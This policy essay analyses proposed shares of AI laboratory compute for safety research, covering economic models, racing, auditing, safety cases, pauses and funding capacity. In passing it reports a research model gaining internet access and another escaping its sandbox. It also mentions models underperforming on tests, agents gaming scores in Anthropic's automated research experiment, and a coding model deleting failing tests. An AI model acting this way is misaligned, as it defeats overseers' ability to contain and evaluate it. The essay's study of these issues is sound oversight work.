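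| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Learning also depends on the amount of safety compute, not only its share | 59% | 35% |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75% | 59% |
| A quarter of the final monthly danger continues after the takeoff period | 96% | 85% |
| All of it continues | 99.98% | 99.25% |

The last two rows matter because the baseline assumes that the danger ends as soon as AI surpasses human scientists, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues past that point, extra safety research during the takeoff period may achieve very little.

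The fourth row changes another debatable baseline assumption, that the knowledge gained per month depends on the share of compute given to safety but not on the amount. Compute grows eightfold during the takeoff period, so a constant 5% share provides eight times as many chips at the end as at the start, yet in the baseline they produce no more knowledge per month. If the amount also matters, a laboratory could learn faster without raising its safety share.

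The 63.5% threshold is more stable when only the danger changes. It is the same whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or 90%, because changing this probability scales the hazard from both sources equally. It also stays above 60% for takeoff periods of 9 to 36 months.

The advice to do safety research early is less secure. Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research. Lifland and colleagues expect time late in the takeoff period to be more valuable, partly because smarter AI can help with alignment. Under Gan's formula, safety's share should rise relative to customers' share only if safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive. A tenfold speedup, like the one Gan assumes for capability research, would easily meet that requirement, but other conditions must hold too.

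Safety work that also advances capability is a particular difficulty, because Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix the two. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With the shares unchanged, the probability of catastrophe rises by only 0.6 percentage points.

When safety work also advances capability, the regulator can require more of it, because faster progress brings customers better models sooner and makes up for some of the service they lost. A regulator who set the shares without knowing about this effect would leave the risk as much as 5.9 points higher than one who knew. When safety work doesn't advance capability, uncertainty about how productive it is raises the risk by at most 0.15 points at the same budget. This suggests that a regulator should learn which safety projects also advance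 capability before trying to measure exactly how productive they are.

### When laboratories race

The laboratory in Gan's model has no rivals that respond to what it does, but real laboratories set their safety budgets while competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The model has no customers whose compute could be moved to safety, so any extra safety slows the firm down.

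As more firms join the race, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it might as well try to win.

The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They can also make it safer in a market with few firms, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous in a crowded market.

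A low safety share may therefore reflect pressure from competitors more than the managers' view of how much safety is enough. For the same reason, the average share would be a poor benchmark in an industry where laboratories are racing each other.

But economists disagree about how competition affects risk. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and find that they race when the risk of disaster is low, but both slow down without any government telling them to when it is high enough. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, laboratories that think the danger is small will be the hardest to slow.

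*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model of takeoff to three competing laboratories. Requiring each to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, chosen to serve the laboratories' joint interest, lowers it to 4.1% and lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 69.

The 4.1% figure is not a realistic target. By the model's formula, a takeoff period of 69 months would leave less than 0.1% of compute for capability research, and total compute would have to keep doubling every six months for almost six years. The laboratories' joint payoff also leaves out the customers who would wait years for better models. Still, the comparison suggests that a rule about safety shares could miss most of the available risk reduction if laboratories could still race.

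The two race models also differ on how much a laboratory can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### Why 14.77% is not a recommended share

The 14.77% safety share depends on the laboratory's starting split, how much service customers may lose, and the square-root rule for valuing that service. It doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so the same budget would allow the same share if the probability of catastrophe were 5% instead of 75%. If value rose in direct proportion to compute, a budget of 11.5% would allow a safety share of only 10.2%. If value rose with the fourth root of compute and only customers gave up compute, that budget would allow 22.4%.

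Gan chose the 11.5% as a policy setting instead of deriving it by comparing costs and benefits. In the baseline, more safety research always reduces the risk, so the regulator uses the whole budget, whatever its size. A reader can use the model to find which sacrifice improves safety most, but not to judge when a laboratory has done enough.

A rough cost-benefit calculation can test whether 11.5% is too little. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5% and a catastrophe would kill everyone. A budget of 11.5%, spent at a constant rate, lowers the probability to 3.1%. Tripling the budget, which raises the safety share to about 31%, lowers it to about 1.9%. Across 340 million Americans, that further reduction saves about 4 million lives on average, worth around $40 trillion at $10 million each. At Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the extra service that customers lose would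 sell for about $23 billion over 18 months. The larger budget would easily be worth it even if the service were worth a hundred times its price.

That calculation relies entirely on the fitted productivity of safety research. Readers who accept that estimate should want a much larger share than 14.77%, even if they think the risk is low. If they reject it, they can still use the model to compare sources of compute, but they have no reason to treat 14.77% as a benchmark.

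## Fixed shares proposed for AI: a fifth, a quarter, a third

Some people have proposed a share for AI without basing it on a model like Gan's. The best known examples are OpenAI's promise of a fifth, a call by leading scientists for a third, and two proposals from 2026 that use a quarter.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI gave no calculation to support the 20%.

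The promise can be read in at least three ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of compute a year, and its compute then tripled every year, as its spending on compute did between 2025 and 2026.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original chips, for all four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
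| A fifth of one year's original compute, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |

The third reading doesn't account for the words "to date", though some commentators took the promise roughly that way. Safety would get 40 times as much compute under this reading as under the second. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, safety would get more compute under the first two readings than the table shows.

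The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

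If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise under the first and third readings. The second required only about 5% of the first year's compute, so it is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise under that reading. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its promise because it had published neither the total nor a method of counting.

This 20% is easy to confuse with another OpenAI figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of the extra compute its new safety monitoring uses. That compute goes to a safeguard rather than research, and the 20% is relative to the compute used without monitoring, not the total. If monitoring adds 20 units to a job that uses 100, it takes about 17% of the combined 120.

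### A third of the R&D budget

In a May 2024 paper in Science, Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. The co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who, like Bengio, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A laboratory whose safety researchers use few chips could spend a third of its budget on safety while giving that work much less than a third of its compute.

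The paper makes a good case that safety research is behind. It lists unsolved problems, such as how to oversee systems whose work people can't fully check, and estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. But it includes no calculation to support a third. Even if 2% is far too little, the right share could be 10% or 50%.

The paper's closest thing to a reason for proposing a third is its remark that safety funding should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a budget covers only safety and capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as product design. It is also unclear why they should be equal, since a dam's spillway, which keeps floodwater from destroying the dam, doesn't have to cost as much as its turbines.

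The call still shows that many well-informed scientists thought spending was much too low, but it is much weaker evidence of how far spending should rise. Since "ethical use" could include work on privacy and bias, a company might reach a third while doing little research on keeping control of its models.

### A quarter by 205 points

ptd's post asks companies to commit 25% of compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many tests of ability into one score. The share would then rise as models improved. The 25% comes from the unconfirmed range for nuclear plants, and the 205 comes from a separate argument about damage.

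1. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster, did about $700 billion of damage.
2. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which did about $3 billion to $6 billion of damage. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.
3. The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Each doubling of that length used to go with a rise of about 5 points on the index, so ptd assumes that 5 points also double the danger.

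Damage of $3 billion to $6 billion has to double about seven or eight times to reach $700 billion. At 5 points per doubling, that adds 34 to 39 points to the 169, for a score of 203 to 208. On this reasoning, AI at about 205 points could do as much damage as Chernobyl, so safety should get the same share of spending in AI as it does at nuclear plants.

The post calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 10 points instead of every 5, the same argument would set the threshold at about 242. Using the Japanese government's $190 billion estimate for Fukushima instead of the Chernobyl figure would set it at about 196. One hack is also a poor starting point, because the loss depended on how much money Binance held as well as how capable the attackers' AI was.

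Even a perfect forecast of the damage AI could do wouldn't justify spending a 25% share on safety. The share of a reactor's cost that goes to safety depends on the price of containment buildings and emergency pumps. An AI laboratory that could do equal damage might need a larger or smaller share, depending on what its safety research could achieve.

ptd's better argument is political. The post describes 25% as "obviously, not enough", since the AI Futures Project's model expects AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task to arrive at about 210 points. By ptd's own rule, that is only one doubling of danger after the commitment takes effect. But ptd thinks companies might actually accept 25%, and that a specific commitment with a specific trigger would prepare institutions for a stricter one.

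Whatever its size, a share that rises with capability makes more sense than a constant one if the danger rises too. However, someone would have to measure the capability of models that companies haven't released, and a company could make its models underperform on the tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some of the tests private and training a model on the relevant tasks to see whether its earlier scores understated its ability. They also suggest having AI auditors look for signs that the company had trained the model to underperform.

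### Minimums and caps from the AI Futures Project

Lifland and colleagues' 25% is a much greater demand. In their example, the US government requires each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company that just met both minimums would have 5% left for capability research, so safety would get 83% of its R&D compute. In Larsen and Dean's sample accounts, R&D uses 68% of compute, so a company that gave safety 25% of its total compute would be using 37% of its R&D compute for safety.

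These minimums are meant to slow AI development. The minimum for customers could do that alone, but Lifland and colleagues add one for safety research to balance feasibility with safety. They would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if a company effectively spent all of it on capability. If the research made models safer without advancing capability too much, the government could raise the minimum to about 25%. They also recommend an early pilot with a minimum of 5% to 20%.

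A cap on capability research is even further from being a measure of adequate safety research. Larsen and Dean propose capping it at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland mentions a 10% cap on compute for AI R&D as another example.

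Larsen and Dean also illustrate a milder version, in which capability R&D falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and research with minimal effect on capability rises from 4% to 11%. But a company could obey the same cap by giving all the freed compute to customers. Its safety research would then stay at 4% of total compute, while safety's share of R&D compute rose from 6% to 17%. A reader who saw only the share of R&D compute would think that safety research had almost tripled.

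The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, doesn't propose a fixed share. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If AI passed that threshold, incentives would move resources from that research towards serving users, building applications, making models safer or helping society withstand AI's effects. This avoids imposing burdens before the danger appears, but it depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

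### How an auditor would check a share

Lifland treats regular, audited reports on compute as the first step towards almost any rule about compute. Larsen and Dean describe how companies could produce these reports.

1. **Log the work.** The company records every job on its chips, with who ran it, when, on what kind of chip and with what code or data. It also records which jobs and AI agents a job started, so that nobody can hide a training run behind a harmless first task.
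2. **Classify it.** People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they advance capability. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, and converts hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. **Publish the result.** Every two weeks or so, the company reports how it divided its compute, how it made the estimate and how large the errors may be. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not advancing capability.
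4. **Audit it.** An independent auditor verifies the report.

Adjusting for chip speed can change safety's share of compute a great deal. Suppose safety researchers use 30 hours on old chips for every 70 hours that other researchers use on new ones, and an old chip does a third as much work per hour. Safety then gets 30% of the hours but 12.5% of the compute.

The sample in step 3 would be more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. The company would draw it in proportion to compute. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute were really capability research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some, compared with about 26% if only 1% were. The auditor would still have to recognise the work as capability research.

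Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking the compute the auditor can see and making sure there is no other compute. The second part may be harder, because a company could run experiments in an undeclared data centre or have another company's AI model do the research. The records are also limited by privacy, since some customers don't let the company keep their conversations.

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a rule that moves tens of percentage points away from capability research, but too large to check the 4% that goes to safety research in their own sample accounts.

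They would start by putting the reports under SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. Liability for false statements should make executives more careful, but it wouldn't stop employees from deceiving their managers.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Monitoring model safety doesn't necessarily involve examining how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with a wider job, which includes monitoring measures like its published compute allocation.

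### Which work counts as capability research?

Larsen and Dean count work that serves both safety and capability as capability research. Their main examples of capability research are experimenting with algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and using existing models in any way to help with these.

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

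Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and knowledge. If the narrower definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider counting some safety work or product development as capability work.

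Some of the hardest cases to classify are routine laboratory work. Suppose researchers train a coding model not to cheat, for instance not to delete a test that its program fails. The model becomes more honest and writes better code, so Larsen and Dean's rule counts the whole project as capability research. Or suppose a safety team tests whether a model can do AI research by itself. The test helps the company decide what precautions to take, but if another team uses the scores to choose the next training method, the test has also advanced capability. Even serving customers can count partly as capability work, because a company may train its next model on their conversations.

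Nobody has a reliable way to divide each project's compute between safety and capability, though doing so would seem fairer. A simpler improvement would be to report mixed work on a separate line. People who wanted to slow AI could add it to capability research, and people judging a safety budget could calculate safety's share with and without it.

Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on compute, since such work can't use much of the allowance. But a safety researcher might spend a year on a theory and use almost no compute, so a disclosure designed for such a limit could miss some of the most valuable safety research.

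Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of the classification problem by making companies publish what they do with their safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. By default, companies would publish all results and code, except code that would reveal details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an auditor with access to the full records for permission to withhold more.

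The incentive may be weaker than it sounds. Once a company has to use 25% of its compute for published work, it can't use that compute for secret projects, so it will want the published project that helps it most. If a capability project would be worth $4 million to the company even after competitors had copied it, and a safety project would be worth $1 million, the company would prefer the capability project. Auditors would have to stop it, which means they would have to tell safety work from capability work, a judgement the publication requirement was supposed to avoid.

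Requiring publication could also make the research worse. Lifland and colleagues expect that too strict a rule would discourage companies from using their latest code in safety experiments. The researchers might then study an older system with different problems. Lifland and colleagues suggest instead letting the research stay private while auditors check that it is about safety and estimate how much it would help the company's main models.

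### Is a fixed share a good rule?

A fixed share is easy to understand and gives every company the same target. It also leaves officials less discretion than a judgement about risk would. Lifland and colleagues point out that a government couldn't easily use a compute rule to punish a company it disliked, and that bribery would be easier to catch because a company either met the limit or didn't.

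This simplicity depends, however, on how work is classified. At a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on compute, a 25% minimum makes the safety label worth up to $2.5 billion a year. Managers can exploit the label without lying, by describing mixed projects in terms of their safety benefits and assigning borderline staff to the safety team. Supporters of compute rules have good replies, including random samples, legal liability and a definition that counts doubtful work as capability research. But that definition also penalises a company whose best safety ideas happen to make its models more useful.

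A fixed share also doesn't measure the quality of the research. A careless team that runs an experiment on 1,000 chips contributes ten times as much to the target as a careful team that gets the same answer with 100. The minimum may even discourage efficiency, since a company that found a method that needed less compute would have to use the savings on other safety research to meet it.

A fixed share of a company's compute can grow faster than safety research can use it. Suppose compute quadruples every year, so that a 25% share grows from 25 units to 400 in two years. If safety research can use all 25 units at first, but the amount it can use only doubles each year, it will be able to use 100 units by then, and the other 300 will go to projects of little value. A supporter could reply that safety experiments need more compute as models grow, and that AI agents may soon be able to run many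 more of them. These predictions about research capacity may be right, but they could justify a different share each year.

People who want to slow AI also reply that even wasted safety compute isn't advancing capability. This works as a defence of a cap, but it doesn't show that the safety research is adequate, since leaving the chips idle would slow capability research just as much.

Lifland and colleagues also object to constant percentages, because when such a rule limits AI R&D, most of the time it adds comes at relatively low levels of capability, while they think time is most valuable late in the takeoff period. They still see a use for a minimum, because a company that only has to keep its immediate risk low may neglect research that takes years to produce results.

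A low minimum could protect that long-term research from being cut whenever a competitor releases a better model. It should come with audited accounts, which would be useful even if nobody agreed on the right share. Nobody can yet test whether laboratories that devote more of their compute to safety research produce safer models, because the only detailed figure covers a single week at Anthropic.

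## Requiring a level of safety instead of a level of spending

A company could devote 25% of its compute to safety research, as some people propose, and still release a dangerous model. An alternative is to set how much risk is acceptable, or what evidence the company must produce, and let that requirement determine spending. Regulators approve drugs and aircraft this way.

If we knew how spending reduces risk, we could work out what such a rule costs. Suppose, as in the cybersecurity example, that spending $z million lowers the chance of a disaster from v to v/(αz + 1). To bring the chance down to a limit p, the company must spend

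z = (v/p − 1)/α.

The table takes v as 10% and α as 0.1, for a company that spends $5 billion a year on R&D.

| Limit on the chance of a disaster | Cost of meeting it | Share of R&D spending | Cost if research doubles α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $90 million | 1.8% | $45 million |
| 0.1% | $990 million | 19.8% | $495 million |

Here the safety share depends on how strict the risk limit is and how good the methods are. As with drug trials, better methods reduce the share without raising the risk. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a cost-benefit calculation can help. The stricter limit costs an extra $900 million and lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than $100 billion of damage.

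A company can also comply by not building the model. If no known method can meet the limit, that is its only option, whereas a minimum budget never forces a company to stop.

### Thresholds and safety cases

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a particular harm that a company or regulator will accept. AI companies more often use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

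In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Capability thresholds show when a model needs more protection, but not how much. OpenAI itself decides how much is enough. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

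A later OpenAI framework, written with legal requirements in mind, specifies how much harm counts as severe. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, harm is severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A full risk threshold would also set a maximum probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident each year.

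Whatever the threshold, the company has to show that its system meets it, and it can do this with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a company might claim that its staff can safely use a new model as a coding agent. It could argue that the model has no harmful aims, that a monitor would catch harmful actions, and that the model can't leave its sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as test results or reports from people who tried to break the sandbox. If a reviewer finds the evidence for the monitor weak, the company learns where to spend more, which it couldn't learn from a rule that only sets the share of its budget to spend on safety.

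OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

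### What OpenAI and Amodei propose

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the containment.

Some of these requirements are easy to check. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could time this without knowing what the system cost. But a fast stop helps only if someone notices the problem, so passing the test wouldn't show that the model is safe.

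Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start to train it and before their staff use it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or testers they license would examine each model.
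3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The government could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

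These rules control what a company does and must show, but let it decide how much to spend. Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so a company that followed the rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. As the chemical firm's example showed, liability is a weak incentive when the harm exceeds the company's value, which is one reason to have rules as well.

### What a delay costs

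Waiting is one of the largest costs of these rules, as it is in drug development, but safety budgets leave it out. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) divides safe development into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, which is the ability to hold back when necessary. Research spending can pay for the first two, but capability restraint may cost a laboratory far more than its safety research.

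OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. At $50 billion a year, 11 days of the company's compute costs about $1.5 billion. If half of that was for R&D, as in 2025, and a quarter of the R&D compute stood idle, the pause wasted about $190 million of compute. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI could have used the chips for other work. The company also said the pause hurt it competitively (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

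A pause can also change safety's share of R&D. After a different model escaped its sandbox that summer, OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Moving researchers and chips to safety work raises that share. Leaving the chips idle also slows the company down, but may not raise the share.

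Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was mainly meant to make the model's weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

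The delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the median effect at two to three days, though he thought the model behind the estimate slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's other research continued, so by January the company should have better methods for training the model. The table compares the delay with other measures, including the cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean proposed.

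| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI R&D, as Anthropic is trying | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |
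| A cap on capability R&D at 15% of compute | An intelligence explosion comes about a year later |

The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that the rule lasts throughout AI's takeoff. All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which favours a much greater slowdown, and depend on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up research. Still, the six-week delay would be small even if the estimate were ten times too low.

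How much the delay hurt Anthropic is also uncertain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay did it little harm. The two or three days also don't measure the delay's main benefit. If Anthropic used the time to stop someone from stealing its next model, the delay could have been well worth it.

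### Nobody can yet measure whether a powerful model is safe enough

The main objection to safety requirements is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover (2026) makes this objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and argues that reviewers would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

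Supporters of safety requirements also disagree about what would make a model safe enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making AI safe enough would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. An auditor asked to decide whether a model was safe enough would face the same disagreement.

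Some of Westover's other objections would apply even with perfect measurement. Thieves could steal a dangerous model that a company never released, or the methods for making one. A rule that takes effect only when a model is nearly too dangerous may also leave no time to negotiate with other countries.

One reply to the measurement problem is that it is a reason to fund research. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model is safe. Releasing a safe model is worth $10 billion to society, and releasing a dangerous one does $200 billion of damage. Without a test, releasing the model would lose $11 billion on average, so it is better not to release it. A test that passes 90% of safe models and half of dangerous ones doesn't help, because releasing the models that pass would still lose an average of $1.9 billion per model tested. If research reduces the share of dangerous models that pass to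 10%, releasing the models that pass gains an average of $6.1 billion per model tested.

This is a good argument for research on measurement, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed, or how soon. The argument also depends on regulators refusing weak evidence, because a company that can get approval with a bad test has little reason to pay for a better one.

Westover wants to develop a science of risk assessment but doesn't think the government should wait for it. In the meantime, the government could ban companies from using models less than six months old for AI R&D, or limit the compute they use for it. Lifland thinks the government should also be able to block dangerous models now, even though they are hard to judge, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Until risk can be measured better, regulators may have to use rules about time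 and compute, which are easier to check.

### Can the field use more money?

Even if better measurement is worth billions, the benefit of giving safety research more money depends on what the next dollar buys. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can use before returns fall sharply.

Suppose a field spends $300 million a year on 600 researchers at $500,000 each, and experienced researchers can train only 200 newcomers a year. If donors double the budget at once, the field can have 800 researchers by the end of the year. If it spends the whole $600 million on them, each costs $750,000. Spending has doubled, but the number of researchers has risen by only a third, and two thirds of the new money has gone into higher pay. Higher pay may eventually attract better researchers, but they can't be trained this year.

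Donors also have too few people to assess grant proposals. Julian Hazell (2026), a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate, which covers policy work as well as research. At Coefficient Giving, promising proposals sometimes waited too long or failed because nobody had time to assess them properly. Hazell thought the field was short of talent in many ways but far from limited by money or ideas.

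Hazell was about to join another funder and was encouraging people to become grantmakers, so some enthusiasm is expected. But an earlier comment by Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the same organisation, partly supports this account. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants. However, when the organisation looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. A donor with more staff could help to create such projects, as Hazell recommends, but that takes longer than funding existing ones.

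Plenty of people seem willing to do the work. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, takes groups of around 100 and admits 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per group. Some of those it rejects would presumably have done well with a good supervisor. The shortage may be of experienced people who can train others or run an organisation. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders, through *Project Tailwind*, to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which suggests that a very large funder couldn't find enough people to lead new projects.

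Others in the field think the problem is which work gets funded. An anonymous grantmaker argues in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* that many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while donors give huge sums to prestigious ones. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, thinks that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. But another researcher replied that one ambitious programme, on understanding how models work internally, had probably hurt the field by drawing people away from better work. If experts disagree this much about which projects help, the average return on extra money must be very uncertain.

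Some researchers outside the large laboratories lack the compute they need. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. That would be a trivial sum at a frontier laboratory, so an extra dollar may achieve much more outside one.

The money may also be unreliable. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to safety funding if those companies lost 80% of their value, since many donors' wealth depends on AI. An organisation that fears such a fall has reason to hire slowly even when it has plenty of money.

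This evidence mostly concerns donors and the groups they fund. A frontier laboratory already has managers, computers and hundreds of skilled researchers, and it can move some of them from capability research to safety. Grantmakers' difficulties therefore don't show that a laboratory couldn't use a larger safety budget well.

### What $18,000 of automated research bought

AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers by turning compute directly into research. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents made substantial progress on one alignment problem for about $18,000.

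The problem was how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, then measure how much of the performance gap it recovers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model scores 70% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

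Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. In the example above, those results would be scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The agents cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 an hour. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 to $1 million a year, two researchers cost about $12,000 to $38,000 for a week. So despite their low hourly rate, the agents cost about as much as the researchers, but they achieved far more. The $18,000 doesn't include the work of the people who chose the problem, built the agents' tools and checked the results.

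Anthropic also found that the gains didn't carry over reliably. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on new coding tasks, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model.

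The problem was also unusually well suited to automation, because a computer could score every attempt. If Westover is right, there is no such score for whether a powerful model is safe. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make some safety research much more productive, but it doesn't show what safety research costs in general.

### Falling costs make a share harder to interpret

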